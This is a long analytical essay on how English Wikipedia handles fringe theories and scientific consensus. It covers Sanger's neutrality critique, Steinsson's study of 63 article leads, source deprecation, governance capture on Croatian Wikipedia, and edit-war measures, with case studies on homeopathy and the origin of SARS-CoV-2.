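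Sanger, in *Revive the original neutrality policy*, argues that Wikipedia's neutrality depends on an earlier judgment about sources that isn't neutral. People with different worldviews trust different sources, so an encyclopedia that rules some out in advance will be biased before anyone starts writing. He thinks Wikipedia has narrowed its range to what he calls "GASP" (globalist, academic, secular and progressive) views.

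Wikipedia's community holds that a source's reliability can be judged without reference to its conclusions. Under the verifiability policy, articles should rely on independent, published sources with a reputation for checking facts, and academic and peer-reviewed work is usually the best on science, medicine and history. Under the neutrality policy, bias alone doesn't disqualify a source. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, an editor with 25 years' experience says that reliability depends on context, and that disputes over due weight push editors to find more and better sources.

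This reply works best in the natural sciences. Peer review, university departments and national academies exist independently of Wikipedia, and a geologist can check a claim about rocks without consulting it. But some circularity remains. Editors reject a journal such as *Homeopathy* because it is outside the mainstream, and then use mainstream journals to show that homeopathy is fringe. This reasoning is sound only if mainstream journals are better at finding errors than the journals editors reject, which no Wikipedia rule can prove. The problem is smaller for somebody who only wants to know what most scientists think, since most scientists publish in mainstream journals. It is larger for politics and recent events, where academic sources are scarcer and more depends on which news outlets editors trust.

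### One word for hoaxes and serious hypotheses

"Fringe" can describe both a perpetual-motion machine and a hypothesis that a few competent researchers are still testing. The guideline's three classes are meant to distinguish these cases. The guideline also forbids unsourced negative labels, and its term "alternative theoretical formulation" avoids suggesting fraud. According to Wikipedia's essay on what FRINGE is not, the guideline applies only to questions of scholarship and science. An unpopular political opinion therefore can't be fringe in this sense and is a matter for due weight.

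Those distinctions help only if editors make them in the article. If an article merely calls something a "fringe theory", readers can't tell whether experts consider it impossible, poorly supported or unlikely. The label doesn't give a model that information either, and the model might well add "debunked" because that word often appears near "fringe" elsewhere.

The laboratory-leak theory of the origin of COVID-19 is hard to classify. Sanger, in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, objects that Wikipedia's article states in its own voice that no evidence supports the involvement of a laboratory. He calls this widely disputed, including by the FBI and the US Department of Energy. Versions of the theory range from an accidental infection to elaborate conspiracies, and one verdict can't fit all of them equally well. It is also unclear which experts should count. Virologists can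 study the virus's genome and its relatives, but whether an accident happened at a particular laboratory is partly a question for investigators. There is also little direct evidence of expert opinion, since the survey that Vickers and colleagues mention was small. Readers therefore need the article's reasons and sources more than its label.

### Does rejecting false balance mean taking sides?

Sanger objects mainly to the idea of false balance itself. He helped write the early neutrality policy, and his last draft, from January 2002, required an article not to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". On this view, readers of a neutral article shouldn't be able to tell what its writers think. Sanger argues that anyone who calls the balance between two positions false has already declared one of them true and the other false. He therefore thinks Wikipedia should drop the term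 and, as a general rule, give competing views equal space. It could still report that astronomers regard the flat Earth as pseudoscience, as long as it attributed that judgment to them.

In his later essay, Sanger separates two questions that editors can confuse. One is about the world, such as whether a virus escaped from a laboratory. The other is how an article should describe the different answers. He thinks editor consensus should settle only the second.

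His argument against proportional space doesn't quite work, because equal space can misrepresent how widely each view is held, whichever side is right. When most geologists rejected continental drift, an article that gave both sides equal space would have misreported geologists' views, even though drift was later proved correct. An editor could have recognized that error without knowing whether the continents moved.

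The same example supports him on plain statements of fact. If that article had said in Wikipedia's own voice that continents do not move, it would have taken the wrong side. The policy allows this risk for claims that reliable sources don't contest, because attributing every such claim would suggest disputes that don't exist. Editors can reduce the risk by attributing a view while experts still seriously dispute it, as the policy already requires.

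Sanger's proposal for equal space would also go further than the early Wikipedia policy he wants to revive. In the Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia’s neutrality?* (2026), he writes that Wikipedia accepted from the beginning that extreme minority views could reasonably receive less attention than majority ones. For some academic disputes, he does allow space in proportion to support among academics, but he calls this an imperfect solution.

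HaeB and Bri (2025) covered the proposals in *Larry Sanger returns with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia"; WMF publishes transparency report*, an article for The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write. In the discussion below the article, one longtime editor conceded that Wikipedia could perhaps present other perspectives better, but argued that an encyclopedia should describe the prevailing view of its time and not give minority positions extra room in case they later prevail. Another pointed out that Wikipedia already has articles on Catholic, Islamic, Jewish and Hindu views of evolution, but thought it couldn't put those views on an equal footing with the scientific literature in the main article on evolution.

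Wikipedia has since barred Sanger from editing. The ban came after he asked his followers on X to help sway an internal policy in favour of "greater viewpoint diversity", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *A Wikipedia Founder Is Barred From Editing Articles on the Site* (2026). The ban was a penalty for recruiting outside support, so it doesn't answer his argument.

His proposal to use wording such as "Astronomers generally regard this as pseudoscience" instead of "this is pseudoscience" would help readers who want to know what experts think, because it identifies who agrees. But he would also have editors avoid the word "consensus" in science unless agreement is universal and several replicable studies have established it. By that standard, editors couldn't write that there is a consensus even that a virus causes COVID-19, because agreement in the survey by Vickers and colleagues was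 not unanimous.

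## How English Wikipedia came to state scientific consensus as fact

In English Wikipedia's early years, editors described what supporters and critics of an idea believed and avoided taking a side, even where nearly all scientists agreed. Sanger would like them to treat disputed science much like that now. Today they state in Wikipedia's own voice that homeopathy is a pseudoscience. The neutrality policy was already in force in the early years, but editors now interpret it differently.

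Steinsson documented this change in the *American Political Science Review* in 2023. He measured how the wording of articles had changed, then examined what had happened to the editors who argued over it.

### Sixty-three articles over two decades

Steinsson chose 63 articles on topics that public debate has linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories, extremism or fringe rhetoric. They cover health, climate, history, religion, race and several other areas. He read each article's introduction, called the lead, because most people read that part and editors fight over it most. He took a stable version from the end of each year between 2001 and 2020, checked more often if the page changed a lot, and placed each version on a five-step scale.

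The homeopathy article moved up from the second step of the scale to the fifth. Ijaz quotes several versions of its lead in *How conflicts and population loss*, a summary for the American Political Science Association, and Skepchick's *Study* matches them to steps on the scale.

| Step | How the lead treats the fringe view | Homeopathy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fringe normalization | As legitimate, without criticism | The article began at step 2 |
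| 2. Teach the controversy | As one side of a live dispute (A says X, B says Y) | 2001–2006: a "controversial system of alternative medicine" |
| 3. False balance | With emphasis on the critics' evidence, but attributed to "some scientists", and with room for supporters to reply | 2006–2013: "regarded as pseudoscience", with no convincing evidence that it works |
| 4. Identification of the fringe view | As contrary to the "scientific consensus", though supporters still get some space | 2013–2015: the scientific community regards it as a sham |
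| 5. Proactive fringe-busting | As wrong, stated as fact in Wikipedia's own voice, with an account of its flaws | From 2015: "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience" |

On this scale, "false balance" refers only to step 3. In the term's wider sense, a step 2 lead is also falsely balanced if most experts are on one side.

None of the 63 leads moved towards the fringe. Older articles tended to start low on the scale and climb, while newer ones tended to start near the top. According to Skepchick, the articles on vaccine hesitancy and conversion therapy changed similarly to the one on homeopathy.

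Scientific opinion on homeopathy probably changed much less than the article's wording did. The 2006 lead quoted a 1998 medical review, published three years before the article existed, that called homeopathy "placebo therapy at best and quackery at worst". Later research may explain part of the change, but a reader who compared the 2005 and 2015 versions would probably be wrong to conclude that scientists had turned against homeopathy in between.

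The move from step 4 to step 5 also removes useful information, because the 2013 lead named the group that rejected homeopathy and the 2015 sentence doesn't mention scientists. A higher score on the scale therefore doesn't mean the lead described expert opinion in more detail.

### Why one reading of the rule won

Steinsson argues that the change came from inside Wikipedia, mainly because editors on the losing side of early disputes left or were banned.

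Wikipedia's early neutrality policy was ambiguous. It required editors to represent significant views fairly but didn't specify what was fair in each article. Early editors generally took it to mean describing the controversy, and they accepted weak sources as long as the text named them. Wales seemed comfortable with the ambiguity. In 2006 he said of the term "neutral point of view" that "a community fills it with meaning over time".

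Editors then split over what the rule required. Steinsson sorts them into an anti-fringe camp and a pro-fringe camp. On the homeopathy page, pro-fringe editors questioned the use of *New York Times* and *Washington Post* reporting, wanted sceptical studies presented as opinion, and tried to add rebuttals from homeopathy organisations. Anti-fringe editors wanted the sceptical findings stated in Wikipedia's own voice and opposed material that relied on those organisations.

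Some of these disagreements became edit wars, in which editors repeatedly undo one another's changes. Two reached the Arbitration Committee early on. The 2005 case on climate change arose from a fight over whether articles should reflect the scientific consensus or give weight to people who disputed it. The 2006 case on pseudoscience concerned how to describe pseudoscientific ideas and minority views within science. The rulings largely supported some of the anti-fringe camp's positions. The committee penalised editors for their behaviour, mainly prolific pro-fringe editors but also some anti-fringe ones.

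*Canceling disputes as the real function of ArbCom* (Bri, Ca and Bayer, 2023) reviews a study of the Arbitration Committee based mostly on interviews with Wikipedia insiders. The study found that the committee's function is to make disputes go away, and that it does not actively promote truthful content. Because the committee was not acting as a scientific panel, its early rulings are poor evidence about climate science or homeopathy, though they affected how later editors wrote about both.

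New guidelines also helped the anti-fringe camp. Editors created one on reliable sources in 2005, one on fringe theories in 2007 and MEDRS in 2008. The writers were a fairly small group of experienced editors, including many from the anti-fringe camp who were involved in related disputes at the time. Anyone could join the discussions, and the guidelines needed the usual editor consensus. Steinsson doesn't think the guidelines were designed to win particular arguments, but they were useful for that. An editor who wanted to remove a homeopathy organisation's rebuttal could now cite a guideline as well as the general policy.

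Early victories made later ones easier, partly because experience is a big advantage on Wikipedia. Editors who stay learn its complicated rules, take part in the central discussions and have a better chance of becoming administrators. The larger side in a dispute also has an advantage. If three editors want to remove a sentence and one wants to keep it, each of the three can delete it once, but the fourth has to restore it three times and is more likely to break the limits on undoing other people's work.

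Some pro-fringe editors kept fighting the new consensus and were banned, while others left or edited less. Still others adapted, for example by insisting that if the *New York Times* criticised a left-leaning politician, Wikipedia should state the criticism as fact. This helped establish the reading of the rules that pro-fringe editors had opposed.

To check whether the losses went beyond the 63 articles, Steinsson sampled hotly contested votes on how the neutrality policy applies to fringe topics. He then looked up whether the voters were still active, had cut back, had left or had been banned. Pro-fringe voters disappeared at a higher rate than anti-fringe voters. He adds that the raw numbers understate the effect, because many of the pro-fringe voters who left were highly prolific editors, while many of the anti-fringe voters who left had never edited much.

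His three examples of disaffected editors are less helpful on science, because all three were unhappy about politics. One, with about 65,000 edits, complained of liberal bias. Another, with 27,000, had organised a project on conservatism, and the third had compiled figures that supposedly showed bias against conservative editors. They may also have been unhappy with the science articles, but the examples don't show it.

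### How editors came to rank sources

In Wikipedia's first years, editors had very lax standards for sources. By the middle of the 2000s they were giving priority to scientific publications but didn't clearly separate reliable from unreliable news outlets. In 2007 they set up a noticeboard for judging sources. After years of argument there and elsewhere, they voted in February 2017 to deprecate the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, so articles generally may not cite it for statements of fact. Supporters pointed to the paper's reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. Opponents replied that it was reliable on some subjects.

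Over the next four years, editors deprecated 38 more sources. Steinsson thinks they could do this because many of the people who used to block such decisions had left. He says a proposal usually needs sound arguments and about two-thirds of the votes. If 60 editors want to ban a source and 40 don't, the proposal fails. If 15 of the opponents then leave Wikipedia, the same 60 supporters make up about 71% of the voters, and the proposal can pass without anyone changing their mind.

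Such a ban can change an article's wording as well as its footnotes. In Steinsson's example, the *New York Times* calls something a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagrees. Editors once would have attributed each claim to its paper. After they rated the *Post* unreliable, its objection no longer counted as a dispute between reliable sources, so they could state the *Times*'s description as fact.

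In 2018, editors began to collect their verdicts in the perennial sources list. It now has five main categories:

| Category | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Independent, with a reputation for checking facts | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Daily Telegraph* |
| Marginally reliable | Editors have no consensus, or reliability depends on the case | *National Review*, *Salon*, *China Daily* |
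| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally avoid it | *The Federalist*, *Daily Kos*, sites with user-written content |
| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, except for uncontroversial statements about itself | *Daily Mail*, *The Epoch Times*, Occupy Democrats, Grokipedia |
| Blacklisted | On the spam blacklist because of persistent abuse | Natural News, Healthline, Breitbart News |

A source can have several ratings. Editors consider the *New York Post* marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on most other topics. They rate the technology site CNET generally reliable before October 2020 and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles generated by AI. Breitbart News is both deprecated and blacklisted. Even a source with a good rating must meet MEDRS when cited for health claims.

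Editors also change their ratings of sources. In 2010 they decided that Fox News was politically biased but generally reliable. In 2020 they advised caution with its reporting on science and politics, partly because it had downplayed the COVID-19 pandemic and allegedly spread misinformation about climate change. By June 2024 they considered the network generally unreliable on both subjects. They still rate its coverage of other topics separately.

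The Critic, a British magazine, counted 16 right-leaning outlets among the deprecated sources at one point. It argued that the more sources editors reject on one side, the more articles will lean towards the other. The example of the two New York papers shows that this can happen. But the count could show that the decisions were unfair only if the outlets on each side were equally accurate. The effect is likely to be smaller in medicine or geology, where articles depend less on newspapers.

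### Testing the study

Steinsson has better evidence that the wording changed than for why it changed. Others can check his scores because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles and he published examples of the language from every lead. His assignment of individual editors to the two camps is harder to check because, as a review in The Signpost (2023) points out, the published data don't include it.

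The scores depend on one researcher's judgment. Another coder might have put the 2006 homeopathy lead at step 4 instead of step 3 because it included the remark about quackery. A coder who follows an article year by year also knows which version came first and may expect it to be more lenient. Still, the difference between "controversial" and "is a pseudoscience" is too large for these problems to explain, and it's hard to see how a second coder could have found a change in the opposite direction.

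A more serious limitation is that Steinsson did not choose the 63 articles at random, though he considers them representative of topics linked to fringe claims. A fringe idea that experts later accepted, as they did continental drift, might no longer have counted as a fringe topic and so might have been left out of the sample. That makes it less surprising that no article moved towards the fringe. The study can't show how quickly editors would respond if experts changed their minds in favour of an unusual idea.

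His definition of the camps also mixes science with politics. The anti-fringe camp includes editors who were liberal and opposed conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, while the pro-fringe camp includes those who were more supportive of conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism. The Signpost says the paper gives little justification for this definition, and questions how far the results apply to other countries, other language editions or topics less prominent in American culture wars. Some editors may have been politically conservative but held mainstream views on medicine. If many of them left because of political articles, their departure would do little to explain the lead of the homeopathy article.

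Steinsson considers several other explanations. The election of Donald Trump, the Brexit referendum and the spread of fake news in 2016 came too late to be the main reason editors became stricter, because the wording had already been changing for more than a decade and the homeopathy lead reached its final step in 2015. He also argues against the explanation that new editors brought different ideas, because newcomers had to adapt to the existing rules or leave, and many of the earliest editors on pseudoscience pages already described themselves as scientists or as having advanced degrees.

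Editors might also have changed their views. Steinsson finds that many in both camps voted consistently for years. However, *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016) finds that contributors' political slant becomes less extreme as they gain experience. That study concerns politics, so it doesn't directly contradict Steinsson, but it suggests that some people moderate their views instead of leaving. Some editors could have left while others moderated, which fits fairly well with Steinsson's third group, the editors who adapted.

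The articles may have changed because their sources did, and this is the explanation that matters most for using Wikipedia as a proxy for consensus. If reviews had become firmer and editors had followed them, the new wording would show Wikipedia's rules working as intended. Steinsson answers that the articles moved in the same direction across his topics, while news and research did not. This is persuasive for the sample as a whole but doesn't settle individual cases. For instance, the evidence that humans are warming the climate grew stronger over those two decades, so part of the change in the climate articles may reflect the science.

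Sanger agrees with Steinsson that the meaning of neutrality changed, but regards the change as a betrayal of the rule he wrote. In *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia* (Sanger, July 2026), he called on the site to give up the label "neutral point of view". He had asked Anthropic's model Claude to choose ten culture-war topics and find the two most clearly biased statements in the lead of each article. A model given that instruction will normally return 20 statements whether the articles are badly or only slightly biased. The exercise can therefore provide examples to argue about, but it doesn't measure how biased Wikipedia is.

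The articles can be accurate even if Steinsson is right about the cause. Medical reviews support an accurate description of homeopathy even if editors reached it because their opponents gave up. But the process he describes could work the same way if the winning editors were wrong. In his conclusion, he suggests that dissatisfied citizens moving abroad may have similarly strengthened illiberal governments in the European Union.

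### The Croatian edition

Croatian Wikipedia shows what can happen when a different group gains control. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that a small group of administrators controlled it from at least 2011 to 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. When other editors objected, the administrators undid their work and blocked or banned them. *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, a summary by the Community Data Science Collective research group, adds that the administrators used fake accounts and rewrote the history of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War.

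The Croatian edition had the same core content rules as the English one. Steinsson uses the contrast between the two to argue that those rules didn't make English Wikipedia's path inevitable. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the English edition is far larger and each language edition sets most of its other rules itself.

Serbian Wikipedia is a closer match for the Croatian edition. Kharazian and colleagues chose it for comparison because the two are roughly the same size and age, share much of their language and culture, and faced similar threats. The Serbian edition resisted those threats more successfully, so a small edition in that region was not bound to fail.

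In both the English and the Croatian cases, experienced insiders gained influence while their opponents left or were banned. English Wikipedia's editors mostly used open votes and published guidelines, while the Croatian administrators used bans and fake accounts. The Croatian material was mainly about history and politics, so it is only indirect evidence about how an edition might describe vaccines or climate change. But administrators who can block everyone who disagrees about a war could presumably also block someone for citing a medical review.

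Judgments about sources vary between editions too. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, which English Wikipedia deprecates. In 2022 the European Union's East StratCom Task Force, which monitors Russian disinformation, reported that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions were citing pro-Russian disinformation sites that the English edition had blacklisted.

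The same written rules can therefore produce different accounts of a consensus, depending on who applies them. A plain statement of fact on English Wikipedia usually suggests that editors found no serious dispute in reliable sources, but on Croatian Wikipedia in 2015 it could have meant that administrators had blocked the people who knew of one. The wording might be identical in both cases, so anyone relying on such a statement needs to know which edition it came from and when, and to check whether its sources support it.

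## Edit wars over contested science and how to tell whether an article is stable

Even within one edition, an article's text can change from day to day. Developers collect a snapshot, which is a copy of the article from one moment. If editors were fighting over the article at the time, the snapshot can preserve wording that they removed an hour later.

### How an edit war starts and ends

Suppose an article says that a herbal remedy does not relieve pain, and an editor changes this to "may relieve pain". A second editor undoes, or reverts, the change. If the first editor then argues for the new wording on the talk page, nobody has broken a rule. An edit war begins if the first editor instead restores the new wording, the second reverts it again, and neither stops.

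Wikipedia forbids edit warring, even by editors who are right. Under its three-revert rule, an editor may not make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, even if each revert concerns a different passage. A fourth revert just after the 24 hours usually counts as a violation too. Administrators typically respond to a first offence with a 24-hour block. A slower edit war, with perhaps one revert a day, also violates the edit warring policy.

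Editors may revert obvious vandalism, such as obscenities, as often as they like, but a slanted edit made in good faith doesn't count as vandalism. An editor who keeps removing a misleading claim about vaccines is therefore subject to the limit on reverts, and may be blocked even though the removals make the article more accurate.

According to Steinsson, a typical edit war ends with the earlier text restored and the dispute moved to the talk page or a noticeboard. If the reverting continues, an administrator can block the people involved or protect the page, which temporarily stops some or all editors from changing it. Protection keeps whichever version is up when the administrator applies it, which may be one that editors later reject.

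Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee designates subjects with persistent disruption as contentious topics, including COVID-19, climate change, pseudoscience, and complementary and alternative medicine. A single uninvolved administrator can then limit everyone on a page to one revert a day, or require consensus before anyone restores a disputed change. These restrictions reduce reverts without settling the disagreement, so a low revert count is weaker evidence that the article is stable than it would be on an ordinary page.

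### A measure of controversy

Counting edits is a poor way to find edit wars, because an article can get many edits without conflict. In *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) based their measure of conflict on pairs of editors who have reverted each other.

Their program first computes a short code from the text of every version of an article. If two versions have the same code, their text is identical, and whoever saved the later one has undone the changes in between. The program keeps only the mutual reverts, since a one-way revert is often just somebody cleaning up vandalism. It then calculates:

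M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

For each mutually reverting pair, Nᵈ and Nʳ are the numbers of edits that the reverted and the reverting editor have made to that article. The program takes the smaller of the two numbers for each pair, adds these minimums over all pairs except the highest-scoring one, and multiplies the sum by E, the number of editors involved in mutual reverts. Taking the smaller number gives little weight to vandals, who seldom make many edits before administrators ban them. Leaving out the top pair keeps a dispute between two people from being scored as a wider edit war.

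Suppose four editors have made 200, 120, 40 and 5 edits to an article, and four pairs of them have reverted each other:

| Pair (edits by each) | Smaller number | Counted? |
|---|---:|---|
| 200 and 120 | 120 | No, highest pair |
| 200 and 40 | 40 | Yes |
| 120 and 40 | 40 | Yes |
| 120 and 5 | 5 | Yes |

The counted pairs add up to 85, so with four editors M is 4 × 85, or 340. If a fifth editor with 100 edits trades reverts with the two most active editors, the sum rises by 200 to 285 and M becomes 5 × 285, or 1,425. Yasseri and colleagues call an article controversial when M is above 1,000, so this one now qualifies. They chose that threshold by comparing scores with human judgments.

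Of the 3.2 million articles on English Wikipedia in January 2010, about 12,000 scored above 1,000 on the measure and fewer than 100 scored above a million. Serious edit wars were therefore rare, though they took up a lot of editors' time.

In most of the controversial articles, the fighting either grew, peaked and died down as editors reached a consensus, or never stopped, usually because new editors kept arriving. A small group of articles alternated between edit wars and calm. In a sample of 44 articles about solid facts and concepts, a new war began after about 1,300 edits on average, so a quiet month on such an article is weak evidence that the dispute is over.

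How the wars end matters more to someone who wants to know what scientists think. Yasseri and colleagues concluded from reading talk pages that debates rarely end on their merits, and usually end because outsiders intervene, people become exhausted or one group plainly outnumbers the other. This impression isn't based on a count, but it fits Steinsson's account of how the stricter editors prevailed.

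The measure also misses an editor who restores one disputed sentence but leaves other recent changes alone, because the resulting version doesn't exactly match any earlier one. Automated editing programs can affect such scores too, as *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia* (2014) mentions. M almost never falls, so an article that was heavily disputed in 2008 keeps its high score even after years without conflict. The rise in M over the past year is a better guide to whether an article is stable now.

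A high score doesn't mean that scientists disagree, either. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2013) ranked articles in ten language editions by the same measure. The English top ten included global warming, circumcision, and race and intelligence, as well as a list of people employed by World Wrestling Entertainment.

### Are politically contested science articles less stable?

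Gene Likens complained of errors in Wikipedia's acid rain entry and tested the complaint with the geographer Adam Wilson. In *Content Volatility of Scientific Topics in Wikipedia*, Wilson and Likens (2015) compared three articles on subjects they considered politically but not scientifically controversial with four they considered uncontroversial. They analysed every version from June 2003 to July 2012. The last column below is a rough calculation from their averages.

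| Article | Edits per day | Words changed on days with an edit | Views per day | Edits per 10,000 views |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Global warming | 1.9 | 110.9 | 15,549 | 1.2 |
| Evolution | 1.3 | 142.3 | 6,260 | 2.1 |
| Acid rain | 0.5 | 36.2 | 2,954 | 1.7 |
| General relativity | 0.4 | 19.7 | 2,060 | 1.9 |
| Continental drift | 0.3 | 23.6 | 1,335 | 2.2 |
| Heliocentrism | 0.3 | 25.2 | 1,026 | 2.9 |
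| Standard model (particle physics) | 0.2 | 9.4 | 1,202 | 1.7 |

All three contested articles had more edits per day, and more words changed on days with an edit, than any of the other four. The differences were statistically significant. Wilson and Likens argue that such frequent change makes it hard for experts to check an article or to spend time on corrections that may not last.

But they also point out that people viewed the contested pages more often, which makes the cause hard to identify. Relative to its readership (last column), the global warming article had the fewest edits of the seven, and heliocentrism had the most. The calculation is crude, because the view counts begin only in 2008 and include visits by computer programs. Still, it suggests that popularity could explain much of the difference in the number of edits. Popularity is a weaker explanation for the difference in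 words changed, though a day with several edits will have more changed words.

The sample is also tiny, and the researchers chose the articles and sorted them into the two groups themselves. They did not measure accuracy, so an expert rewriting 500 bad words counts the same as a vandal deleting 500 good ones. The study does show that the text of a well-known science article can change a lot while the science stays the same. Yasseri and colleagues had already found that the average time between edits had almost no correlation (−0.03) with their controversy score, so a high edit rate is a poor sign of an edit war.

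### The origin of SARS-CoV-2

The origin of SARS-CoV-2 is a harder case because the evidence was changing while editors argued about it. In December 2020, an editor in *Talk:Wuhan Institute of Virology/Archive 4* relied on Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, and objected that nobody had substantiated the supposed consensus against a laboratory leak, so the fringe-theory guideline didn't apply. Another editor cited a 2020 paper in *Nature Medicine* and replied that the broad consensus favoured a natural origin, that Ebright wasn't a virologist and that he had made his case in the popular media.

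Wikipedia's rules require a claim of consensus to cite a source on how many scientists hold the view, and a paper arguing for a natural origin isn't such a source. No major expert body had yet reported on the virus's origin. In March 2021, a team of Chinese and international scientists convened by the World Health Organization judged a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The organization's director-general said this finding was not definitive and the possibility needed more investigation.

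Editors also argued about which sources they could use. MEDRS covers claims about a virus's symptoms but not its origin. In a July 2021 enforcement request to Wikipedia's administrators, an editor accused of demanding medical-standard sources agreed that MEDRS did not apply. The editor wanted to use only peer-reviewed papers, not preprints, and argued that anyone who wanted to restore material from preprints needed consensus first.

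This had a lasting effect on the footnotes. By 2026, editors were citing about a dozen sources, including CNN and *National Geographic* as well as scientific papers, for the statement that most scientists believe in a natural origin. MEDRS would have discouraged the news reports, but some of them state what most scientists think, which a laboratory study normally doesn't.

Expert opinion became easier to document in the meantime. A 2021 review in *Cell* called transmission from animals the simplest explanation. In July 2022, two papers in *Science* linked the start of the outbreak to a market in Wuhan. In the 2024 survey of 168 experts, which Vickers and colleagues noted was small, respondents gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a laboratory leak 21%. These figures are average probabilities, not the shares of experts who believed each explanation, and they mean that the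 typical respondent had not ruled out a leak.

Intelligence agencies were more divided. In August 2021, four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, the FBI favoured a laboratory leak with moderate confidence, and three agencies were undecided. The Department of Energy came to favour a leak in 2023 and the CIA in 2025, both with low confidence. Also in 2025, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens concluded that the weight of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but said the question would stay unresolved without more data from China.

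Editors added the CIA's judgment to the article on the laboratory-leak theory, in a section on intelligence agencies, and noted that such assessments evaluate the credibility of sources and aren't scientific research. They also added a 2026 study in *Cell*, which found that the virus's pattern of mutations resembled the patterns seen in natural outbreaks. The introduction in the 2026 version mentions no intelligence agencies and still states that there is no evidence that a laboratory was involved.

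That is a defensible account of what scientists think, because other researchers can't check a low-confidence judgment based on undisclosed intelligence. It is less adequate as an account of what may have happened, which the agencies were also investigating.

The article also includes claims with different degrees of certainty. In the introduction, editors use "scientific consensus" for the claim that nobody engineered the virus, and the weaker "most scientists believe" for the claim that it spread to humans naturally. Further down, they say that a leak has not been definitively ruled out and that a minority of scientists favour it. Elsewhere, they describe a natural origin as the scientific consensus by the autumn of 2022. A stable article can contain all of these statements, and a model that receives only one may express more or less certainty than the article as a whole.

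### Homeopathy

The Arbitration Committee's case on acupuncture led to the special rules for complementary and alternative medicine. The same rules cover homeopathy, whose article shows that a dispute can last for years even when the medical evidence consistently points in one direction.

Yasseri and colleagues ranked the most controversial Wikipedia articles using copies of the site from March 2010. Only two subjects, Jesus and homeopathy, appeared in the top 100 in all four of the English, German, French and Spanish editions. Homeopathy was also in the top ten in German and Spanish.

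The reviews were much less divided than the editors. The 1998 review that editors quoted in the English introduction was already dismissive. A 2005 *Lancet* comparison of homeopathic and conventional trials found the results compatible with homeopathy being a placebo. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council concluded in 2015 that there was no reliable evidence that homeopathy was effective for any health condition. The English introduction reached its final, firmest wording that same year, so the Australian report may have contributed.

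Slow changes in wording are more of a problem than daily fighting for someone taking a snapshot. The English lead kept roughly the same position from 2006 to 2013, so its wording would have looked settled across a few versions from one month in 2010. But models trained on copies from that month and from 2016 would have learned noticeably different statements.

Readers also can't tell from the revert history how the dispute over homeopathy differs from the one over the origin of SARS-CoV-2; they have to check the sources. Editors fought over both, but on homeopathy they disagreed about how to describe a fairly consistent body of reviews, while on the virus they were also waiting for evidence.

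### What a snapshot can catch

Vandalism can introduce brief errors, as it did in the acid rain article. Wilson and Likens report that on 30 November 2011 an anonymous editor replaced the article's opening definition with a crude dismissal of the subject. Another editor soon reverted this, but more vandalism followed. On 2 December somebody inserted a reference to research "on elfs", which stayed for over seven hours.

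A more worrying edit came later that month. The article said that acid rain doesn't directly affect human health because the acid is too dilute. Someone briefly changed this to say that it does, because the acid is too concentrated. This edit is harder for a reader or a filter to spot than the elves because it looks like an ordinary sentence.

An error that lasts seven hours is present for about 0.08% of a year, so a single snapshot of one article will probably miss it. But if each of a million articles contained one such error a year, at unrelated times, a snapshot of all of them would include about 800 errors.

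Edit wars are riskier for the individual article. If two versions of a sentence alternate and each is up for half the day, the snapshot is equally likely to contain either. If an administrator then protects the page for a week, one version stays up all week, and it may be the one that editors eventually reject. Steinsson avoided this problem by using stable versions.

### Signs that an article is unstable

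A reader can check for the following signs by hand, and a program can check for most of them using the article's public history.

| Sign | What suggests a live dispute | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Several experienced editors have recently undone one another's work | Vandalism inflates simple counts, and revert limits can hide a disagreement |
| Maintenance tags | A notice at the top questions the article's neutrality or accuracy | Editors may never add one, or may leave it up after the dispute |
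| Protection | An administrator recently restricted editing because of a dispute | Many pages have long-term protection against vandals |
| Talk page | Editors are still arguing about the sentence in question | Old arguments can fill a page long after they end |
| Age of citations | The newest source is older than important new evidence | An old source may still be correct |

Mutual reverts are the best of these signals for finding a dispute, as long as the program looks at recent ones. Controversy tags are less dependable. Yasseri and colleagues found that the English articles on Gdansk and euthanasia had none, even though editors disputed them heavily. Protection doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the acid rain article was usually protected and vandals still managed to edit it.

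On English Wikipedia, the length of the talk page correlates moderately with the controversy score (0.54). Using length as a check would fail on the Hungarian edition, where editors tend to fight in the article itself and write little on the talk page. Length also doesn't show what people are arguing about, which may be a photograph, so someone checking a claim about vaccine safety should search the discussion for that claim.

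The age of the citations can reveal a problem even on a page where nobody is fighting. In June 2024, on Wikipedia's *Talk:COVID-19 pandemic*, an editor asked for a newer source for a sentence on the virus's origin, or for its removal, because the source dated from 2021. The editor also distrusted the source as a publication of the US National Institutes of Health, which had helped fund research in Wuhan, but it was the review in *Cell*. Asking for a newer source was still reasonable, because the two papers in *Science* had appeared after the review. In the 2026 version of the article on the laboratory-leak theory, the newest of the four sources for the statement that no evidence supports a laboratory's involvement dates from 2023. The statement may still be right, but readers can't tell from those sources whether anything published since then has changed it.

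## How accurate Wikipedia is, and what the accuracy studies measured

A Wikipedia article can be stable but wrong, or contain no false sentences and still mislead readers about what experts think. Researchers have studied Wikipedia's accuracy for about twenty years, but their studies test different things. Anyone using Wikipedia as a proxy for scientific consensus has three separate questions to ask, and a sentence about a herbal remedy could fail on any of them.

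| Question | How the sentence could fail |
|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | The article says that the remedy relieves pain, but it doesn't |
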